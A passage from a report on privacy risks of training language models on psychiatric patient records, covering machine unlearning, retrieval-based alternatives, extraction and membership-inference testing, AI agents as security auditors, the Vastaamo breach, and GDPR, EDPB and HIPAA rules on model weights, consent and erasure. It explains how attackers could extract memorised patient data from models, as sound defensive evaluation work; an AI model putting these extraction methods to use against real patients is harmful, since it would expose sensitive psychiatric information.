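where L_forget is the loss on the records to remove and L_retain is the loss on the records to keep. Lowering L makes the unwanted records less predictable and the others more so. Nothing limits how far L_forget can rise, so a model can reach the goal by producing nonsense.

Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) tested four removal methods in *AMNESIA*. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 8,820 published, de-identified patient notes and questions about them, then tried to remove 5% to 25% of the patients from the model. When they chose the patients at random, two methods left the model useful but removed little. A third removed the answers but left the model repeating itself. The method in the formula, applied to a single layer, worked well for up to 15% of patients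 but collapsed at 20%.

The two gentler methods also removed particular answers while leaving the models with much of the information in the notes. They hardly changed the models' answers to questions about each patient that Davoudi and colleagues had held back. Unlearning some patients made the models less accurate about others with the same condition, which is worrying for a psychiatric clinic where many patients share a few diagnoses. Even the smallest test removed about 440 patients at once, whereas patients usually withdraw consent one at a time.

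A lower rate of correct outputs after unlearning doesn't prove that the information has gone. The patient's diagnosis may have dropped from the model's most likely output to its second most likely, where repeated sampling can still extract it, and quantisation may make it the most likely again. A better test compares the model with one retrained without the patient's data. If unlearning worked, both models should assign the patient's record about the same probability under several kinds of prompt.

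Retraining is often easier than unlearning. Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned each model for their psychiatric app in about half an hour. A clinic that keeps its training data and settings in order could retrain an adapter overnight whenever a patient withdraws. *REMEDI* (2026), another medical unlearning benchmark, describes retraining as too resource-intensive for removing small amounts of data, which is true of very large models.

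### Leaving patient records out of training

A clinic may not need to train on patient records. It can instead search them for relevant passages and give those to an unmodified model, along with a few good examples of the answers it wants. Once the clinic deletes a note and its entry in the search index, the model can no longer use that note.

In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) tested a system that ran open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters locally. They supplied the models with patient leaflets on the antidepressant escitalopram and clinician-approved example answers. The system answered 38 of 50 questions and declined the rest. Ten psychiatrists compared those 38 answers with ChatGPT's from mid-2025. They rated the local answers accurate 71.6% of the time, compared with 78.9% for ChatGPT's, and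 complete 70.3% of the time, compared with 56.3%. The safety ratings were almost identical, at about 84%, but the psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT's answer in 57.6% of comparisons.

The study used public leaflets instead of patient records, so it is better evidence for using the method in patient education than in diagnosis. The paper describes the servers as isolated from any network, but it also mentions an optional cloud processor and remote access through a tunnelling service, which shows how a local system can acquire outside connections.

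A model that searches patient records can still reveal what it retrieves. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) found that several medical models gave useful answers while revealing much of the sensitive information placed in their input. Shorter answers left fewer opportunities for disclosure, with little downside. This risk is easier to manage than memorisation, because ordinary access rules still apply.

If a clinic needs the model to follow its house style or use a particular diagnostic scheme, it can start with written instructions and examples, then try fine-tuning on synthetic conversations. Training on real transcripts makes sense only if these methods fall clearly short on the clinic's own cases.

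### Planted records and what a passed test means

The simplest test before release is to add invented patient records to the training data and then try to extract them from the trained model. These records should resemble real ones, including in how often their details recur. The clinic should also write similar records that it keeps out of training, so that it can distinguish details the model memorized from details it could have guessed.

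A clinic that plants 100 records in the training data and recovers none can be reasonably confident only that the leak rate is below about 3%, which would still allow about 300 leaks among 10,000 patients. If each planted record leaks independently with probability p, the chance that none of n records leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for 100 records and p = 3%. This limit applies only to records like the planted ones and to the attacks the clinic tried.

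A failed test gives firmer information. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

In-context probing detected 12.2% of members at a 1% false positive rate on the HealthCareMagic conversations, which implies an ε of at least 2.5. If the developer had promised an ε of 2, the software or the accounting would be wrong, barring sampling error. Failed attacks cannot prove that ε is 2, however many are run.

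Stibbe and colleagues planted random labels in the training data of 228,508 patients. When validation loss was lowest, the model gave one label a probability above 75% for only two of these patients, and it was wrong about one of them. At a threshold of 55%, it favoured the right label for 30,529 patients and the wrong one for 22,311. The model had clearly stored some information about the labels, but an attacker could learn almost nothing reliable about any individual's label.

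Stibbe and colleagues' finding of no excess disclosure of depression needs more caution. The test generated at most 1,000 tokens from a short opening, but for about a third of the patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared more than 1,000 tokens into the record. They acknowledge that the test could therefore have missed memorised diagnoses. They also planted their labels in a separately trained copy of the model, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original.

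### Testing what different attackers could learn

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents six tests designed in an MIT-led project. The researchers tried them on a model trained on coded hospital records instead of prose.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Trajectory | How closely does the generated record match the patient's real one? |
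| Sensitive diagnosis | Does the model produce a stigmatised diagnosis that the prompt leaves out? |
| Probing | Can a simple classifier find the diagnosis in the model's internal numbers? |
| Membership | Can an attacker tell training patients from others? |
| Perturbation | Does the prediction disappear when the tester changes a personal detail? |
| Subgroup | Do patients with rare conditions, or those over 85, leak more? |

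The team varied how much the attacker knew. The AUC for predicting mental health diagnoses rose from 0.604 with basic demographics to 0.724 with the first 50 codes of the record. The number of patients for whom the model produced such a diagnosis in more than 30% of attempts rose from zero to 202, and the diagnosis was correct for 72% of them.

Much of this may be ordinary medical inference. In a related case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells, and a doctor might also suspect HIV from that count. A more worrying prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls whom the emergency department soon discharged. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts.

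The perturbation test is meant to distinguish recall of a specific patient from a general pattern the model has learned. It involves changing a detail such as the patient's age. If a prediction of alcohol abuse then disappears, the model may have recalled one person. But a model can also learn that alcohol abuse is less common among older patients, and the researchers saw such a pattern. A changed prediction is therefore only a reason to investigate further.

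A leakage test is more convincing when it compares patients in the training data with patients outside it. For each diagnosis, Ronaghi and colleagues selected 400 patients, split equally between those in and out of the training data and between those with and without the diagnosis. They matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. In tests where the attacker knew some of a patient's medicines, the researchers removed any that would reveal the diagnosis. Their code is public, so a clinic could adapt the method, though a small clinic may struggle to find enough matched patients.

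Averages can still hide the risk to a patient with an unusual history. In *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk*, Tonekaboni told Ouyang that the danger of a leak from de-identified data depends on what the leak reveals about the individual. Her team prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Two psychiatric codes, one for sedative dependence and one for a mild manic episode, led the model to predict sensitive conditions with high probability, but the codes alone nearly revealed those conditions. A clinic should examine its highest individual scores as well as its rare cases.

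### AI agents as auditors

Few clinics employ anyone who can run these attacks, but an AI agent might do some of the work. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave three commercial models a trained clinical model, its data set and written instructions for four security tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 audits correctly. GPT-4o completed 11, and one of its failed reports had the right score for every test but gave the total as 34.84 instead of 56.84. The 54 audits cost about $47 in total.

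Auditing a psychiatric language model would be harder than the agents' task. They attacked small programs that predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care from tables of numbers, and they had step-by-step instructions for each attack. Today's stronger agents could probably handle more of the programming, but a clinician would still have to judge which facts a relative might know and which disclosures would hurt the patient.

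The overall score could also mislead a clinic that cares mainly about privacy, because resistance to membership inference counts for only a quarter of it. A model that exposed every training patient but passed the other tests perfectly would score 75 out of 100, enough for a "conditional" verdict. The membership inference test also uses average accuracy instead of detection at a low false-positive rate.

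The audit itself can leak data. Eniolade's agents ran on their providers' computers, so anything they printed while inspecting the data set went to an outside company. A clinic can avoid this by running the agent on a local model. It can also have an outside agent write the test programs and check them on invented patient records, then run the programs on the real records itself.

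## Law, consent and responsibility for psychiatric data in a model

One of the worst known leaks of therapy records began in November 2018, when a hacker broke into Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and downloaded its patient database. No language model was involved. The breach became public in 2020, when he tried to extort the company and then demanded money from its patients. The database covered about 33,000 people, and more than 24,000 reported receiving demands, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. When many refused to pay, therapy notes appeared online. Many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma.

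In February 2026, the Helsinki Court of Appeal sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki to six years and eleven months in prison. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that on 13 July the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, which made the conviction final. Kivimäki denies the attack. The appeals court had released him in September 2025. Police have issued a wanted notice, and his lawyer believes he is abroad.

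Vastaamo victims can receive only 1,000 to 2,000 euros each for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their therapy data was (Piiroinen, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*, 2026). That range follows rulings by Finland's Insurance Court, which had raised the awards of 11 victims (Kaleva, *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia*, 2026). The district court also ordered the victims' identities kept secret in its judgment, *Tuomio R23 3965*. A public list of victims would have identified them as psychotherapy patients, which is the same harm that membership inference can cause.

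Someone who stole a model fine-tuned on psychiatric notes would get much less than the Vastaamo hacker did. The model has no table of names and addresses to send demands to, and the thief could rarely be sure that an extracted passage was real. But even a partial leak could lead to workplace discrimination, social isolation and blackmail, which Mandal and colleagues list among the consequences of identifying a psychiatric patient. Patients' legal protection depends on whether the law treats the stolen model file as patient data.

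### Are the weights personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights meet that definition, a hospital needs a legal basis to store or share them, patients have rights over them, and the theft of a copy is a data breach. If they don't, the GDPR doesn't cover the weights themselves, but it still covers the training records, the prompts and the answers.

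Hamburg's data protection regulator, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. One of its arguments is that a model splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights represent how these tokens relate to each other in different contexts. A fragment such as "ller" doesn't point to a particular person, unlike codes such as vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they can.

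Under the court's case law, a person is identifiable only if someone could identify them by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost and labour. The HmbBfDI also doubts that extraction attacks meet this test, because they take expertise, the attacker needs the training data to check the results, and breaking through safeguards may be a crime in Germany. One research team spent only $200 on 25 million queries, but the regulator objects that this figure leaves out staff time and the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text.

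This view is convenient for local deployment because data protection law would not apply to keeping a model on a hospital's server. Even so, HmbBfDI requires a legal basis for fine-tuning on personal data, recommends synthetic data where suitable, and advises organisations to guard against extraction.

The token argument seems weak, because an ordinary text file also consists of small units that identify nobody, and what matters is whether someone can put them back in order. The argument about effort is better, but it applies more to a general model trained on much of the web than to a clinic's model. A former husband can recognise his family's history without seeing the training data. A receptionist already knows the kind of appointment details that worked as prompts in the tests by Ronaghi and colleagues. A partner hospital that was given the weights doesn't have to bypass any security.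 But the regulator is right that a plausible output does not prove that the model stored it.

Other German regulators take a different view. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), warned that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The Baden-Württemberg regulator considers that a person may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

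### The European test and a model trained on therapy

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected a single answer for all models. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the data:

- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, including by inferring it from probabilities;
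- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

A regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else, including unauthorized people, is reasonably likely to use. An output filter gives little protection against someone who has the weights. A model that only employees can reach may need less testing than a public one. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks included in that test.

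The developer must prove that effective measures were taken. If the documents don't let a regulator confirm this, the regulator can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability. The EDPB suggests that developers document how the amount of training data compares with the number of parameters in the model. In the psychiatric phone app described earlier, the adapter was large compared with its training text, so a clinic that copied the design with real transcripts should expect a regulator to ask about this.

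The table applies the test to four versions of a psychiatric model. The results are estimates, not rulings.

| Model | Who might extract something | Likely status of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated conversations with no real source | Nobody, as far as the fine-tuning data is concerned | The fine-tuning adds no personal data |
| Trained on real transcripts, on a server for staff only | Staff who know a patient; an intruder | Personal data, unless strong evidence shows otherwise |
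| Trained on real transcripts, weights shared with a partner | The partner's staff; anyone who gets their copy | Probably personal data |
| Trained on real transcripts, in an app for patients | Every user, including relatives of other patients | Almost certainly personal data |

Because the test applies "for every person", a model that exposes only a few patients, like those Knolle and colleagues studied, would fail it however well it protected the rest. Masking names would not be enough to pass, since a patient's story can still identify them.

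France's regulator, the CNIL, set out a procedure for applying the test in guidance it completed in July 2025. A developer who trained a model on personal data has to analyse whether the model is anonymous, normally by attempting to extract data from it, and keep a record of the result. The CNIL also treats the model separately from the system around it. If a hospital holds a model that is not anonymous but restricts access so tightly that users cannot extract personal data, their use of the system could fall outside the GDPR, though the hospital would remain responsible for the model. This could help a hospital that keeps the model on a secure server, but not one that distributes the weights in an app.

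The GDPR also prohibits the use of health data, including therapy transcripts, unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, the provision of care or certain research. The EDPB's opinion mentions this prohibition but does not analyse it. Much of the opinion concerns "legitimate interest", a legal basis that companies often rely on when they train models, but a psychiatric clinic that relies on it also needs one of these exceptions.

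The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. The same weights might then be personal data at the clinic that trained them but not at the company that received them. The package would also permit small amounts of leftover health data in AI training sets if removing it took disproportionate effort. Because that exception is for stray details, it would be a poor fit for a model whose purpose is to learn from therapy. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition. The proposal has no effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so a clinic should not design a project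 around it.

### What US law protects

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers and insurers and to the contractors that handle patient data for them. It doesn't mention model weights, but when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed new security rules in January 2025, it wrote that HIPAA protects patient information in AI training data and prediction models. This suggests HHS would not accept the Hamburg view, although it didn't say how to tell whether a particular model contains such information.

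A hospital can avoid HIPAA's restrictions by de-identifying the records before training, and the HIPAA Privacy Rule offers two ways to do so.

The first, called Safe Harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, including names, most parts of an address, all elements of dates except the year, and ages over 89. The list covers relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. In the bakery passage, the town, the month and the brother's name would have to go, while the rift, the funeral and the fire could stay. But a clinic that knew the fire had been in the local newspaper would have trouble meeting the actual-knowledge condition. HHS guidance gives a similar example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.

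The second route, Expert Determination, requires a person with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that there is only a very small risk that the people expected to receive the data could identify a patient from it, and to document why. This suits therapy transcripts better because the expert has to consider whether a patient's whole story could identify them. But it costs more, and the result depends on what the expert assumes a recipient might know.

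Even when the final data set meets either standard, identifiers can remain in the working copies that Tahera and colleagues warn about.

HIPAA gives "psychotherapy notes" extra protection by requiring the patient's specific authorisation for most uses, but it defines the term narrowly. It covers notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyses what was said in a counselling session, and only if they are kept separate from the rest of the patient's medical record. It excludes prescriptions, session times, test results, and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan or progress.

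A session transcript stored in the main record therefore gets no more protection than a blood test result. Clinics can easily end up in this position because recording software often files the transcript next to the draft note. Moving the transcript to a separate system would strengthen the case for protection, but it is debatable whether text produced by a speech recogniser counts as notes recorded by a professional. The rule lets a clinic use psychotherapy notes without authorisation in its own training programmes, where students and practitioners learn counselling under supervision. Applying that exception to training a language model would stretch its meaning.

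Records from federally assisted addiction programmes fall under a separate regulation, 42 CFR Part 2. HHS revised it in 2024 and required compliance by February 2026. A patient can now give a single consent for all future uses of the records for treatment, payment and healthcare operations. Nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. An addiction counsellor's separate session notes are now protected similarly to psychotherapy notes. If a hospital mixes these records into a general training set, it can no longer identify which part of the model the stricter rules cover, so leaving the records out is simpler.

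The security proposal of January 2025 would also change how a hospital must protect a model. Under the existing Security Rule, a hospital can skip encryption if it documents why another measure is reasonable. The proposal would make encryption mandatory with few exceptions, and would require multifactor authentication and an inventory of the technology that handles patient data. The existing rule applies until a final version takes effect, but a clinic that trains on therapy transcripts has good reason to meet the stricter standard anyway.

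### What a patient has agreed to

Consent to treatment or to a recording does not cover training a model. A patient who lets a psychiatrist record a session so that software can draft the note expects the recording to be used for that note. Training uses the patient's words for other people's benefit, and the model keeps traces of them after the recording is deleted. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, so the clinic should ask about training separately. It should also ask before giving the weights to anyone else, because a patient who trusts the clinic's own server may not trust a stranger's device.

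US hospitals have more room to train models on patient data without asking patients. A hospital that trains a model to improve its own services may argue that this is part of its healthcare operations, which need no authorisation. If the aim is knowledge that applies beyond the hospital, the project is research and needs each patient's authorisation, unless an ethics or privacy board grants a waiver because the privacy risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done without one. Given the leaks measured in fine-tuned models, a board should ask for tests of whether patient data can be extracted from the model before it accepts that the risk is minimal.

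The EDPB also asks whether the developer could reach the same goal with synthetic or anonymised data. If simulated conversations would be enough, the case for using real transcripts is weak even when patients agree.

Some patients can't refuse freely. A person in a psychiatric emergency may sign anything that seems likely to get them help sooner. A clinic can leave these patients' data out or ask again once they have recovered. For developers who rely on legitimate interest, the EDPB suggests two extra safeguards, a delay between collecting data and training on it and an unconditional right to opt out beforehand. Both would help these patients too.

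Prisoners and soldiers face a different problem, because someone with power over them may learn whether they consented. US rules for federally funded research limit which studies may include prisoners and require parole boards to ignore whether a prisoner took part. The Department of Defense forbids superiors from influencing a soldier's decision to join a study. These rules address pressure to take part but not the fear of exposure. That fear has some basis, since HIPAA lets providers give commanders certain health information about service members without their consent. If Bandara and colleagues record new conversations during their planned trial with a US Army health centre, the training data would come from the patients with most reason to worry about surveillance.

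A patient cannot consent for other people. When a woman tells her therapist about her brother's drinking, the clinic receives health information about him, but her signature does not give the clinic his explicit consent. Asking him for it would reveal that she is in therapy, so the most practical solution is to remove or change what she says about him before training.

A clinic that asks honestly for consent will lose some data, which is a reason to protect the data better rather than to make consent forms vaguer. According to Mandal and colleagues, many patients are reluctant to have their sessions recorded because they doubt the safety of both the recordings and the models trained on them, and the resulting data sets are small enough to bias the models. Patients who refuse may also differ from those who agree, for instance by being more paranoid or having more to lose.

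### Withdrawal and erasure after training

Under the GDPR, a patient can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but it removes the basis for keeping the patient's transcript in the training set unless another legal ground applies. A research project can sometimes refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research.

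Regulators disagree about whether a request for erasure covers a model's weights. The HmbBfDI argues that the weights hold no personal data, in which case the request applies only to things like the model's inputs and outputs. If the weights do hold personal data, the request may cover them too. The CNIL expects the developer of such a model to retrain it, but the developer can filter the outputs instead if retraining would be disproportionate. The CNIL also accepts periodic retraining that deals with several requests at once.

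The EDPB confirms that regulators can order the developer of an unlawfully trained model to erase part of the data set, all of it, or the model itself. Regulators must weigh the risk to patients against the cost and feasibility of the order, and may consider retraining as an alternative. A company that spent millions on a model could argue that deleting it would be excessive, but a clinic that can retrain an adapter overnight would have a much weaker argument.

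US patients have weaker rights. They can revoke a HIPAA authorisation in writing, but revoking it does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on the authorisation. HIPAA also contains no general right to erasure.

A clinic should promise patients only what it can deliver, and that depends on how far their words have travelled.

| When the patient withdraws | What the clinic can promise |
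|---|---|
| Before training | To delete the transcript and its copies, so that no model learns from it |
| After training, with the weights on the clinic's server | To retrain from the base model by a stated date and delete the old versions |
| After sharing the weights with partners | To send a new version and require partners to delete the old one, without being able to check every copy |
| After releasing the weights in an app or online | To leave the patient out of future versions |

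Approximate unlearning can leave information in the model, so it is a poor basis for any of these promises. A consent form should describe the last two situations in plain words, because a patient who reads "you may withdraw at any time" will probably assume that withdrawal removes everything.

### Two decisions about access

In 2025, NHS England paused work on a model called Foresight over the use of patient data to train it, although nobody had reported a leak. Researchers were training Foresight to predict future health events from the records of about 57 million people in England. Names and other direct identifiers had been removed from the records, and the records and the model stayed inside a secure NHS environment. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that the records included data family doctors had shared for Covid-19 research, and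 that the doctors' representatives had not known it was being used to train an AI model.

Foresight was well protected by the technical standards described so far. The objection was about what the data was used for and whether that use was permitted, which encryption does not address. A psychiatric service could face the same objection if it trained a model on transcripts that patients had allowed it to keep for supervision.

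PhysioNet, the research platform that distributes the de-identified MIMIC hospital records, requires researchers to complete a course and sign an agreement before downloading them. It tells researchers to treat any model derived from the data as containing sensitive information, and to share it only through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. Me-LLaMA, one of the models tested in the Yale study, is available there on those terms.

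This rule avoids having to settle whether weights are personal data. It assumes that a model might contain its training data and protects the model in the same way as that data. A psychiatric clinic could adopt the rule unchanged and require the same permission for access to the weights as for access to the transcripts. Mandal and colleagues go further and conclude that developers of mental health models cannot release their weights at all. That seems right for models trained on real sessions but too strict for those trained only on invented ones.

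### Who decides and who answers

Under the GDPR, the main responsibility lies with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a model trained on a hospital's records, the controller is normally the hospital, even if a contractor does the work. A developer that also uses the records to improve its own product becomes a controller too.

| Who | Decides | Answers for |
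|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to record a session; whether to use the model's answer | The patient's care; an honest explanation of the recording |
| Hospital | Whether to train, on which records, and who may have the weights | The legal basis, security, patients' requests and breach notices |
| Developer | The base model, training settings and tests | Following the hospital's instructions; accurate test reports |
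| Ethics board | Whether research may proceed, and whether to waive consent | A review of the risks to patients and to people they mention |

Clinicians can reasonably be expected to know whether a recording will be used for training, and the hospital has to tell them. Clinicians should not have to judge whether a model memorises text.

A hospital in the EU has to carry out an impact assessment before training if the project is likely to create a high risk for patients, as training on therapy transcripts almost certainly does. The assessment should identify who might attack the model, include the results of extraction tests, and explain why synthetic data would not be enough. The hospital should also look into the base model's origins, because the EDPB expects organisations that deploy someone else's model to check whether its developer used personal data unlawfully, for instance data from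 a breach. A supplier's declaration that it complied with the law is useful evidence but isn't conclusive.

A hospital that loses a model file should treat the loss as a breach of the training records unless it has strong evidence that the weights reveal nothing. Under the GDPR, it must notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless a risk to patients is unlikely, and it must also tell the patients if the risk is high. The Digital Omnibus would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require hospitals to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches. HIPAA presumes that improper access to unencrypted patient information is a breach, and the hospital must tell patients within 60 days unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To meet these duties, the hospital needs a list of whose records went into each version of the model. That list identifies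 psychiatric patients, so it needs the same protection as the records.

The Helsinki Court of Appeal acquitted Vastaamo's former chief executive on 18 December 2025, as Hård af Segerstad (2026) explains in *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence*. The company's patient database had been exposed to the internet from November 2017 to March 2019, and Vastaamo never notified the Finnish regulator of its breach. A lower court had convicted him for failing to encrypt and pseudonymise the database. The appeals court reasoned that the GDPR lists these measures only as examples, and that Finnish health law at the time did not require them. It also held that the criminal provision on data security did not cover a failure to report a breach. The acquittal was not yet final when Hård af Segerstad wrote in January 2026.

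The ruling suggests that a flexible duty to take "appropriate" measures is hard to enforce against an individual, but it doesn't protect a company from fines or from patients' claims for compensation. Nobody has yet written specific legal requirements for storing a fine-tuned model. A hospital can fill part of this gap by naming one person who must approve every copy of the weights that leaves the server, and another who can shut the model down.

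The hospital should also decide before training when it will retire the model. Otherwise the model may outlast the project, the staff who understood it and the period for which patients agreed to the use of their records. Retirement means deleting every version of the model, including backups, and obtaining written confirmation from every partner that it has deleted its copies. The hospital should keep the list of patients for as long as a copy might exist, so that it can warn them if one turns up.
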